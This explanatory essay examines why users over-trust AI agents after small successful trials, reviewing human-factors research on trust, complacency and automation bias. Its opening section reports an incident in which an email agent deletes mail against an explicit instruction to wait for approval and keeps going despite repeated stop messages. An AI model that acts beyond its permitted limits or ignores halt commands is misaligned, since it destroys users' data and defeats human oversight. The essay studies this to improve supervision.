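# Why successful small trials lead experienced users to over-trust autonomous agents

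## The inbox incident and the terms needed to explain it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or deleting email, over many steps. People often try a new agent first on something they wouldn't mind losing. If the trial goes well, they trust the agent with more, and some, including people who have worked with the technology for years, trust it with more than the trial justifies. The problem is older than AI agents, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied it in autopilots, factories and ships. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed much of that research. One of its examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground.

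### What happened to the inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, including email, calendar and chat apps.

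For weeks, Yue ran the agent on what she called her "toy inbox", and it worked well. Then she pointed it at her real one. She told it to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (posts on X, reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting mail without waiting for her approval.

A screenshot she posted covers about three minutes. At 6:00 in the evening she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she typed "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03, in capitals, "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands throughout, with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer that hosted the agent, and killed every process on it.

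Yue's stop messages may have failed because of their wording. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that several readers told Yue that OpenClaw's hard-coded stop command is the plain word "stop". According to OpenClaw's release notes (2026), test version 2026.2.24 adds "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that halt a run. The notes do not mention Yue, so the link to her case is an inference, though a fairly safe one because the new phrases closely match what she typed.

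Another user on X asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose or had made a rookie mistake. She answered that it was a rookie mistake. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her full reply, in which she said she "got overconfident" because the workflow had been working on the toy inbox for weeks, and that "Real inboxes hit different." Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* reports a further post in which she wrote that the agent had "gained" her "trust" on unimportant email.

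She explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces earlier text with a shorter summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process. She thought this might not be the full explanation. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files. She wrote that she might have missed one, but had not yet figured that part out.

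### What she reported and what others added

None of the posts quoted in the coverage says how many emails Yue lost. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent, which told Yue when she confronted it afterwards that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) gives the number as "more than 200" and credits it to Yue, but no quoted post contains it. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) says the agent deleted her entire inbox. The screenshot suggests it deleted less, since the most drastic command shown spared recent mail and anything on a list of messages to keep.

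The story kept growing. In March, Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue's first post had close to 10 million views. He also quoted the researcher Kate Crawford telling an audience at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the entire inbox of "Meta's head of AI safety", a more senior title than Yue's. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on a single press report, understates what happened by saying the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails.

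In retelling the incident, the Daily Star also presents compaction as the established cause, whereas Yue had offered it as her own diagnosis and left one point unresolved. The agent's apology does not settle the matter. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. But her question had just restated the instruction, so the reply is no evidence of what the agent had in its context while it was deleting mail.

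Without the additions, the evidence is one person's account of one evening, backed by screenshots. That is enough to show that this can happen to an expert. Yue works on AI alignment. She ran a trial first, gave the agent an explicit restriction and edited its configuration to make it less proactive, but by her own judgement she still trusted it too much.

The account cannot establish how often such incidents happen. That would require knowing how many people moved an agent from a test inbox to a real one, and how many of them had no trouble and posted nothing. More anecdotes do not help much, because reports of both failures and successes accumulate as more people use the tool, and neither gives a rate. The Daily Star also mentions Chris Boyd, a software engineer whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages after he connected it to his iMessage account, while Krebs on Security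 quotes a security firm, Snyk, on the "remarkable" testimonials from satisfied users. Yue's case also reached millions of readers because of her job title, so it is a poor guide to whether experts make such mistakes more or less often than other people.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Yue spoke of trust, a word people use both for what they think of a machine and for what they let it do. Lee and See distinguish the two. They define trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The agent can be any automated system or another person. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people for ratings. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person actually leaves to the system, and researchers measure it by watching what people do.

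Trust and reliance often go together, but Lee and See list several other factors that affect reliance, including workload, self-confidence and the effort of setting up the automation. Someone with 10,000 unread messages and little free time may hand them to an agent she has doubts about, while someone who thinks highly of the same agent may never get round to connecting it. Reliance also comes in degrees. An owner relies more on an agent that deletes messages than on one that only suggests deletions, and more on an agent that works while she is in another room than on one whose every command she reads.

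Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. Distrust causes problems too. They cite paper mill operators who undermined the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, described both errors to Goldman. In her experience, most people either over-trust their AI agents and clean up the mess or check every output and wonder why AI feels like more work.

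An agent's capability depends on conditions. For weeks the agent did what Yue wanted on the toy inbox, so a good deal of trust was justified there, but it did not do what she wanted on the large inbox. Her trust stayed the same when she switched inboxes, so trust that had been well calibrated became over-trust. It lacked what Lee and See call high *temporal specificity*, which trust has when it follows changes in the system's capability, including changes caused by a new situation. They also describe *functional specificity*, which is trust that distinguishes between the things a system does. An agent can be good at identifying junk email but fail to wait for permission, and a user who has simply come to feel that "it works" will not have separate expectations for the two functions.

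Lee and See define overtrust relative to capability alone, but it is better understood as trust or reliance greater than the system's reliability and the stakes together justify. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes one message in a thousand. Nobody would mind this in a folder of newsletters, but in an inbox with contracts and medical letters, someone would need to watch the agent.

### Complacency and automation bias

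Tom's Hardware attributed the mistake to "complacence", while Yue's own word was "overconfident". The difference matters because complacency, as a technical term, means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A person who glances at one in twenty of the agent's suggestions for a toy inbox may be checking enough, in which case they are not complacent.

Complacency is also different from a trusting temperament. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire designed to measure people's tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See call this result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. Observing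 what people check is therefore a better way to assess complacency than measuring their general attitude to automation.

Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. A user shows it when she approves an agent's list of forty emails to delete without opening any of them. She may delete a bill because the agent recommended it (an error of commission) or overlook a fraudulent message because the agent did not flag it (an error of omission). The deletions in Yue's inbox were a different kind of failure, since she had approved nothing. The reporting afterward was closer to automation bias. News reports and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* repeated the phrase "hundreds of emails", whose visible source was the agent's own message, with no sign that anyone had counted.

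### Two gaps in one incident

Two different things can go wrong between a successful trial and a bad evening, and Yue's account runs them together, as most people's would.

A gap in checking develops when a person looks less closely at what the system does as successes accumulate, until they are checking less than the stakes require. A gap in coverage exists when the trial doesn't contain the conditions that later cause a failure. If Yue's diagnosis is right, the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so she could have read every suggestion the agent made for it for a year without seeing an instruction disappear.

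In her case, the evidence for the coverage gap is stronger than the evidence for complacence. She says outright that the volume of mail was different and that this difference triggered the failure. She says very little about how she checked the agent's work. The agent had gained her trust, and she was on her phone, away from the host computer, when it began to misbehave. She doesn't say whether she was reading its suggestions less carefully in the last week of the trial than in the first. She noticed the deletions while they were happening and tried to stop them, which is more supervision than "complacence" implies.

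The two gaps are worth keeping apart because closing one leaves the other open. A trial on a full-sized copy of the real inbox might have exposed the lost instruction, but it would not have kept Yue attentive through the following six months. If she had closely watched a trial on unrepresentative mail, she would have learned only how the agent handled that mail. The same run of successes can still contribute to both gaps. Each good week on the toy inbox gave Yue a reason to relax without showing how the agent would handle a large inbox. The stop command may be a small example of this, because a user whose agent behaves well for weeks has no occasion to find out which words halt it.

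### Three kinds of experience

"Experienced" can mean at least three things here, but much of the attention went to Yue's job because people assumed a specialist should have known better.

Skill in the work itself, such as an accountant's skill with ledgers or a programmer's with code, lets a person recognise a bad result. Time spent with the tool instead brings fluency and a sense of what the tool usually does. A person with experience of the tool's failures has seen it go wrong, and knows what that looks like and what tends to trigger it.

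Yue knew her own email and had used OpenClaw for weeks, though nobody had used it for very long, since it had been public for only about three months. Her profession had presumably also given her a good general knowledge of how AI systems misbehave. But she seems to have lacked experience of this particular failure in this particular tool. The Daily Star notes that other users had already reported losing days of an agent's context to compaction that happened without warning. In that one respect "rookie" was a fair description, and a test inbox on which everything goes well doesn't change that, because it adds weeks of use but no experience of failure.

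Studies that compare experienced with inexperienced people often mix these kinds together. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Pilots differ from students in flying skill, hours with automated systems, and quite possibly the number of malfunctions they have experienced, so the comparison cannot show which of these raised their reliance. It also doesn't show whether the pilots relied on the automation too much or the students too little.

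## How trust rises with success and falls with failure

Yue's trust in her agent grew over weeks of good results on unimportant mail. Researchers began measuring such growth in trust around 1990, using a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and the experimenters could make a controller fail whenever they liked.

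### The pasteurisation plant

Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the simulation and describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. A pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised. Hotter milk burns and is wasted, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, adjusting the heater by hand and either typing in pump rates or letting an automatic controller set them.

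In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray used a version with two pumps and a heater, each with an automatic and a manual mode. According to the summary in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump fault occurred on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply at each fault. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that the effects of a fault spread over several trials.

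Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, studied how different faults in an automated pump affected operators' trust. The pump might deliver what the operator requested, 10% too much, or an amount that varied at random, and the display that reported its rate could be wrong in the same ways. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Experience alone changed trust very little, with a few exceptions. According to Jieun Lee's account of the results, trust tended to grow with use when the pump was accurate or had the constant error, but not when it was erratic. This makes sense because an operator can learn to correct for a constant error by requesting less.

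### From trust to use

The operators in Muir and Moray's experiments used the automation when they trusted it and preferred to work by hand when they didn't. They also watched trusted automation less, although trust ratings only weakly predict how much people check automation, as the next section explains.

People's use of automation also depends on how confident they are in doing the task themselves. In his thesis, John Lee modeled operators' use of three automatic controllers from their trust in the controllers, their confidence in their own manual control, and their individual biases for or against automation. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use, and a further experiment with different faults gave similar results. Because these figures include the individual biases, they do not show how much trust explains by itself. Yang and colleagues state the rule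 that emerged from this research, which is that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence and take manual control when their self-confidence is greater. A programmer who trusts an agent may therefore still write her own code in a language she knows well, but give the agent the same job in a language she doesn't.

The rule also applies to trust in people. In *The dynamics of trust* (2000), Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan found that trust was related to the allocation of tasks in the same way whether the partner was automation or a person, but the relationship was weaker for human partners.

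Jieun Lee's replication suggests that habit or self-confidence can sometimes outweigh trust. Her participants ran the pump automatically 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original study. Of the nine whose data she analysed, three used only the automatic mode and three only the manual one, so changes in trust during the experiment never led those six to switch. Across all runs, trust and the use of automation had a modest correlation of 0.31. To explain the heavier use, she suggests that automation had become more familiar since the 1980s and that the difficulty of manual control may have undermined participants' confidence.

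### What early trust rests on

Bonnie Muir based the stages in her theory of trust in machines on research on close relationships between people. She proposed that trust rests first on predictability (the machine behaves consistently), then on dependability (it can be relied on as a whole), and finally on faith that it will cope with new situations. Her experiments with Moray showed nearly the reverse order. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and then predictability.

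That result is relevant to small trials because the questionnaire measured faith by asking to what extent the pump could cope with "other system states in the future". If faith comes first, a new user's trust already includes a guess about conditions she has not seen.

Jieun Lee did not find this. In her replication, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at every point she examined, from the first use of the automatic pump to the experiment proper. A second replication, with engineering students, had the same result at most points. The disagreement is hard to settle on this evidence. The first replication recruited only twelve students, all male, and lost three of them when they crashed the plant. At two of the four points, ratings of predictability and dependability were too closely correlated for the analysis to separate them cleanly. The studies were also done three decades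 apart and in different cultures. The order of the stages is therefore uncertain, but the slow rise and sharp fall in trust do not depend on it.

### Trust from one moment to the next

Two faults in 60 trials are too few to show much about how people respond when failures are common. Yang and colleagues gave 75 people a memory test with a decision aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew only that the aid was imperfect. They first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials, they then saw one of those pictures beside a similar new one and chose the one they remembered. The aid recommended left or right, they made a final choice, and the screen showed whether it was correct. After each trial, they marked their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

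Correct recommendations raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, while wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so it took roughly three correct recommendations to make up for a wrong one. An aid that is right 70% of the time gives fewer than that. Trust ended at 56.6 in the 70% group, 73.8 in the 80% group and 81.6 in the 90% group. The aid's reliability had no significant effect on how much each recommendation raised or lowered trust. People trusted the less reliable aid less because it gave more wrong recommendations.

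How much trust changed depended on what else happened in the trial. When people gave up a correct answer because of a wrong recommendation, their trust fell by 5.0 points. When they ignored the bad advice and got the answer right, it fell by only 3.7, although the aid had made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues call this *outcome bias*, judging a decision by how things turned out. This is worrying for anyone who tests an agent where mistakes do no harm, because the user may forgive an error there that would alarm her in real use.

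People also gained more trust when the aid corrected them (1.9 points) than when it agreed with an answer they already had right (1.2). A user who delegates work she cannot do herself may therefore come to trust an agent faster than one who could have done it. After failures, people seemed to lose more trust when they had known the answer, but that difference was only marginally significant.

Most participants finished all 40 trials in about nine minutes, with a few dollars at stake. The experiment is good evidence for the direction and relative size of the steps, but it cannot show how fast trust grows over several weeks of email.

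### Three regularities and a model

Yang and her co-workers have reduced the findings on changing trust to three regularities:

- Trust carries over. A person's trust now depends heavily on her trust a moment ago.
- Failures usually move trust more than successes do.
- Trust stabilises as a person keeps using the same system.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned these regularities into a model. It represents trust by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive quantities, *a* and *b*. Roughly speaking, *a* is the person's stock of good experience and *b* her stock of bad. Their starting values stand for whatever attitude she brings with her. The trust the model predicts is the mean of the distribution:

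expected trust = a / (a + b)

Each success raises *a* by a fixed weight, and each failure raises *b* by a separate fixed weight. The failure weight is larger for most people in Guo and Yang's data.

Suppose a user starts with *a* = *b* = 2, so her trust, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is 0.5. Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 3 to *b*. Two successes raise her trust to 4/6, or 0.67. A failure then lowers it to 4/9, or 0.44, which is below where she started. If the same failure comes after 20 successes, her trust falls only from 22/24 (0.92) to 22/27 (0.81). The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a failure lowers trust less after a long record of success.

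| Successes before the failure | Trust before | Trust after one failure | Failures in a row needed to bring trust below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 34 |

A long record of success softens the loss of trust after a failure. This is sensible if the system and its work stay the same, because one failure in 101 attempts is much weaker evidence of a bad system than one in three. It becomes dangerous when the failure is the first sign that something has changed, because the user with the longest record then has the most outdated experience to discount.

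The model also has a consequence that runs against the idea that people simply trust too much. With a system of constant reliability *r*, and with *s* and *f* as the weights of success and failure, trust settles in the long run at

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

When failures weigh more than successes, trust settles below the success rate. With the weights used above, trust in a system that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. The final ratings in the memory experiment were also below the aid's reliability in all three groups, though the comparison is loose because a mark on a trust scale is not an estimate of probability. Over-trust therefore requires something else, such as a high initial opinion, a chance run without failures, or a change in the work. The last two can easily occur when a trial is small and safe.

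Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had rated their trust in a set of drones 100 times during a simulated surveillance task. Its typical error was 0.072 on the 0–1 scale, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for another model. The model learned from each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, so the test shows that it can follow a person's trust with occasional corrections, but not that a record of successes and failures is enough to predict trust.

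The larger weight for failures is less well supported than the other parts. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the same model to 130 people. In the largest group, the average weight was 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure. Even with these weights, a failure can move trust more than a success does, because trust has more room to fall than to rise when *a* is well above *b*. The second regularity may therefore be due partly to arithmetic, as well as to any special sensitivity to failure.

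### Does trust carry over from easy tasks to hard ones?

The basic Beta model records each task only as a success or a failure. It has no term for how hard the task was, how much mail was in the inbox or how much harm a mistake would have done. Twenty correct decisions about newsletters produce a trust value of 0.92, which then applies to legal correspondence as well. Guo and Yang acknowledge part of this limitation by listing constant ability among their assumptions.

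If a model of trust leaves out operating conditions, it predicts that trust gained on easy work will extend to hard work. Experiments would have to test whether people's trust extends this way, and the studies described here provide only indirect evidence.

In their pasteurisation plant experiment, Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. An email agent looks like a single component to its user. The experiment doesn't establish that trust spreads the way distrust did, but if it does, success at one of the agent's functions would raise trust in the others.

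There is better evidence that people respond to conditions they can see. Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, showed participants a recorded drive in a simulated self-driving car through ten intersections. At some intersections the car braked late and hard, which the study treated as unreliable behaviour, and at some there were pedestrians. Participants rated their trust after each intersection and could press a key if they wanted to take over. Their trust was strongly related to whether pedestrians were present, and the researchers' model includes terms for pedestrians and for visibility in bad weather.

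People do not always carry a single level of trust from one situation to the next. But a pedestrian is a danger that anyone can see and understand. Yue could see that her real inbox was bigger, but not that its size might make the agent lose her instruction. People probably lower their trust when they recognise a danger and otherwise carry it over unchanged. A direct test would let people build trust on an easy version of a task, move them to a harder one without warning, and measure how much they still trusted and relied on the agent.

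### How people differ

Averages hide large differences between people. Lee and See note that in several studies, trust changed substantially with the automation's capability for some people and relatively little for others. Later researchers have tried to sort people by how their trust changes over time, using clustering, a statistical method that groups similar cases.

Guo and Yang found three types of participant. Trust followed the three regularities in "Bayesian decision makers", swung widely in "oscillators", and stayed low in "disbelievers" whatever the drones did. Chung and Yang found the same three types among their 130 participants: 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. These participants steered with a joystick while a detector warned them of threats in drone photographs. The detector was right only 62% to 70% of the time.

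Disbelievers checked the photographs themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. With this detector and scoring system, the extra checking did not give them significantly better detection scores, and they scored lower on steering (562 points out of 1,000, against 695) and overall.

Liu and colleagues found two groups instead of three. The 102 "confident" participants started with more trust in the car than the 36 "skeptical" ones, lost trust more slowly when it performed badly, and trusted it more during the recovery. Splitting participants into these groups improved predictions of their trust by about 30%, while splitting them by age, gender or driving style helped little or not at all.

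The number of types is only a rough guide, because a clustering method will divide almost any set of people and the groups depend on the data researchers give it. It is also hard to predict a person's type. Chung and Yang did so with 70% accuracy from seven personal characteristics, including neuroticism and expectations of automation. But 91 of the 130 people, also 70%, were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that type every time would be about as accurate overall, though it would miss every disbeliever and oscillator. An organisation that wants to know which staff will keep trusting an agent after a failure would learn more from watching them use it than from a personality test.

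### When users shrug off failures

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* that this way of thinking fits conversational AI poorly. Between April and July 2025, they studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries and long interviews in their homes and offices. Many felt that AI had made them more capable, and those who did rarely changed their habits after an error, even a serious one.

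One participant, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using the chatbot afterward. A medical student who got a made-up figure in answer to an investment question said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

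Beacock and colleagues conclude that people can keep using a system even when it is unreliable. They also conclude that, contrary to Muir's stages, attachment doesn't build up step by step. It often surges at the start because users feel newly capable, and then persists despite bad news. On this view, users judge what the tool does for them more than the tool itself.

The first conclusion is about use, which was never expected to depend on trust alone. The medical student's remark describes high reliance with low trust, a combination that Lee and See's distinction between the two allows for. The older models already include self-confidence, so a chatbot that makes people feel capable of things they could not do alone fits into them fairly easily. A user who is unconcerned by one failure is also consistent with the Beta model, in which a failure hardly matters after a long good record. An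 early surge is harder to explain, because the model can start a user off with a high *a* but doesn't account for where that value comes from.

Beacock and colleagues also recruited people who used a chatbot every day, which favours their finding because anyone who had given up after a bad experience was unlikely to be among them. They did not ask for a trust rating after every exchange, so trust may have dipped and recovered without a visible change in anyone's habits.

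Even so, the study describes how large benefits can keep people using a tool whose faults they know well. The operators at the pasteurisation plant had little to gain from the automatic pump beyond a better score, whereas the business owner credited her chatbot with helping her leave a religious cult. Some users weighed the risks quite carefully. One salesman said that a small chance of error was acceptable if the impact of a mistake was "still relatively low".

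His reasoning holds for a chatbot whose answers he can read before acting on them. The participants mostly used tools of that kind, before agents were widespread. If he lets the same tool send messages or delete files, its errors may become more serious even if they are no more likely, and habitually dismissing them will be riskier than before.

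## How checking declines, and when that is a mistake

Someone whose agent has done well for weeks may start to skim its proposals or stop reading them. To call that complacency, a researcher has to show both that people check little and that they should have checked more. The first is fairly easy to show in a laboratory, but researchers argued at length about the second.

### Attention that goes to other work

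*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains complacency by where people direct their attention. It appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. The automated task gets less attention because it is the only one that seems to run without them. So although the word "complacency" suggests laziness or smugness, a person who has stopped watching an agent may be working as hard as ever on something else, usually the work she wanted the agent to free her for.

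Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how this shift could reinforce itself. Each correct result raises the user's trust, and she puts a little less effort into checking the next one. If nothing goes wrong, the saved effort acts as a reward and she checks even less. Skipping a check on a very reliable system almost never has consequences, so such systems should encourage the habit most. A failure has the opposite effect, which the researchers expected to be much stronger. This was a hypothesis, and their data support only part of it.

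### The 1993 experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that such a shift makes people miss failures. Their 40 participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

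The researchers varied the share of malfunctions that the routine detected. For some participants this share stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those with the variable routine. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

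In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the routine, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not its reliability was constant. So participants in the first experiment missed failures because they were looking at the tracking and fuel tasks, not because the failures were hard to see.

The constant condition included a routine of low reliability, so supervisors may stop paying attention to automation that is merely steady, even if it isn't good. An agent that performs about equally well every week is closer to the constant routine than to the variable one, and its owner nearly always has other work to do. Her attention might drift faster or slower than in the study, because the 20-minute figure comes from a simulation in which a missed malfunction harmed nobody.

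### One failure in half an hour

Participants in the 1993 experiments met failures repeatedly, but a good system may fail only once in a very long time. Molloy and Parasuraman studied that situation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), using the same three tasks. The automation failed only once, in either the first or last ten minutes of a 30-minute session.

Among people who had all three tasks, more caught the failure early in the session than late. People who had only the monitoring task caught it equally well at both times. This agrees with the 1993 results. But a third group, which watched for a signal in a simple visual task, also did worse towards the end. Watching for something rare over a long period reduces attention even when the task is dull and nothing competes with it, so competition for attention cannot explain the whole decline.

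Automation itself still seems to make problems harder to catch. People doing all three tasks were worse at catching the single automation failure than at catching engine malfunctions when they controlled the engines themselves.

### Moray's objection

Neville Moray, who had studied trust with the pasteurisation plant, did not accept that results like these proved complacency. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki explained why in *Attention and complacency* (2000). A person with several things to watch has to divide her attention, and she should give little of it to a source that rarely goes wrong. Even a perfect supervisor will therefore seldom check a very reliable system, and she will miss some failures because she was rightly looking elsewhere.

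Suppose the right policy for some agent is to check one action in twenty. A user who follows it exactly will miss about nineteen of every twenty isolated errors, and each miss will look careless to anyone who hears about it afterwards. So a missed error shows only that the user wasn't checking at that moment. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the user should have checked and then find that the user checked less often. Moray called people who check the right amount "eutactic". He also counted checking too much as an error, which he called scepticism.

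The objection weakens the 1993 result but doesn't refute it. Some participants caught 82% of failures, so the three tasks left enough attention to catch most of them, though catching them may not have been worth the attention it took from flying. But the rarity of failures is a poor excuse for missing them when the routine had low reliability throughout, because its failures can't have been very rare.

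*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies Moray's test to data from an earlier experiment with a multi-task flight simulation. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the way with the lowest penalty. People with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties than necessary, but their penalties fell over time. The article concludes that complacency can't explain their poor performance, presumably because complacency should have made their monitoring worse. The trend does count against the idea that success steadily weakens checking. It is weaker evidence that their checking was adequate, because people can improve and still fall short. Any such conclusion also depends on the penalties the modellers chose.

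### Comparing checks with the full set needed

A research group at the Berlin Institute of Technology responded to Moray with a simulator called AutoCAMS, in which researchers can specify exactly what a complete check includes. The participant supervises a spacecraft's life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm and names the fault. The participant can check this diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings before ordering a repair. Each reading is hidden until the participant clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds.

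The log of clicks records what each person looked at. For every fault, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need to verify the diagnosis, then measured complacency as the share of those readings the person did not check. This measure does not depend on whether the aid was wrong, so the researchers can use it to detect incomplete checking even when the diagnosis was correct. A person who checked every necessary reading but still accepted a wrong diagnosis is not counted as complacent.

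*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports one such experiment and analyses data from 23 engineering students. The researchers warned all participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In the 100-minute main session, participants looked at an average of 60% of the relevant readings. The aid misdiagnosed the last of the 14 faults, and 74% of participants accepted the wrong diagnosis.

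The people who missed the aid's wrong diagnosis had already been checking less. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, they looked at 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% among those who later caught the error. Because this difference came before the failure and predicted who would miss it, it is much harder to explain as bad luck, which Moray would say could account for a single miss.

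This reply to Moray is good but incomplete. The full set is a standard of thoroughness, and a thorough check can still waste time if errors are rare enough and other work is pressing. AutoCAMS participants did have other work, including recording a carbon dioxide reading every minute. The standard is fair in their case because the researchers had explicitly told them to check.

A later experiment had more favorable results. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 students on AutoCAMS and gave three quarters of them one of three versions of the aid. In each of three 40-minute blocks, the aid correctly diagnosed six faults. This time the researchers distinguished readings that were necessary to verify a diagnosis from those that were only useful. Participants looked at 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share did not fall from block to block, but they gradually checked fewer of the useful ones.

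The participants had learned which checks they didn't need, which is how Moray expected competent people to behave. The researchers call this an optimisation, though a cruder measure would have made it look like growing complacency.

Participants did check less when checking took more effort. For the simplest faults, which needed two readings, they made 97.6% of the necessary checks. For the hardest, where they had to change a setting and watch what happened, they made 91.1%. The group whose aid carried out the whole repair after one click of approval skipped the most checks on these hard faults. They usually opened the readings but left out the active test. An agent's user faces a similar choice between reading its summary of a change and running the changed program herself.

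### Looking without taking in

At the end of the third block with the aid, it gave its first wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 participants who had an aid, 18 accepted the diagnosis. Of the 14 who had worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Surprisingly, 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed, so unambiguous evidence against the diagnosis had been on their screens. Participants who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit what the aid had told them, while those who accepted it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. They had apparently kept clicking through the readings after they stopped thinking about what they saw.

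Manzey and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment, with 88 students. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what they had just seen. Of the eleven people who accepted it, six had skipped part of the check. The other five had opened everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it.

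These numbers are very small, but they are more convincing when compared with the 77 participants who caught the error. Only four of them could not recall all the readings they had checked.

The finding makes it harder to check whether people are supervising agents properly. A company can record that an employee opened each of an agent's forty proposed deletions before approving them, but the record will look the same whether or not she read them. Programmers who have grown used to approving an agent's code may also be opening changes without reading them.

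### Is the first failure special?

Researchers have long suspected that people handle a system's first failure especially badly when it follows a run of correct performance, which they call the *first-failure effect*. The evidence is mixed, partly because the effect could have two causes. A long run of successes might make people less watchful, or people might do badly simply because they have never seen the system fail, however short the run.

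Some participants in Bahner and colleagues' study had never seen the aid fail in training. During the main session, the aid twice raised no alarm when something broke. The first time, 80% of these participants failed to notice before conditions became critical. The second time, three faults later, only 22.2% failed to notice. Nothing else about the aid had changed, so one failure seems to have been enough to make most of them more vigilant. The group was only about a dozen people, though.

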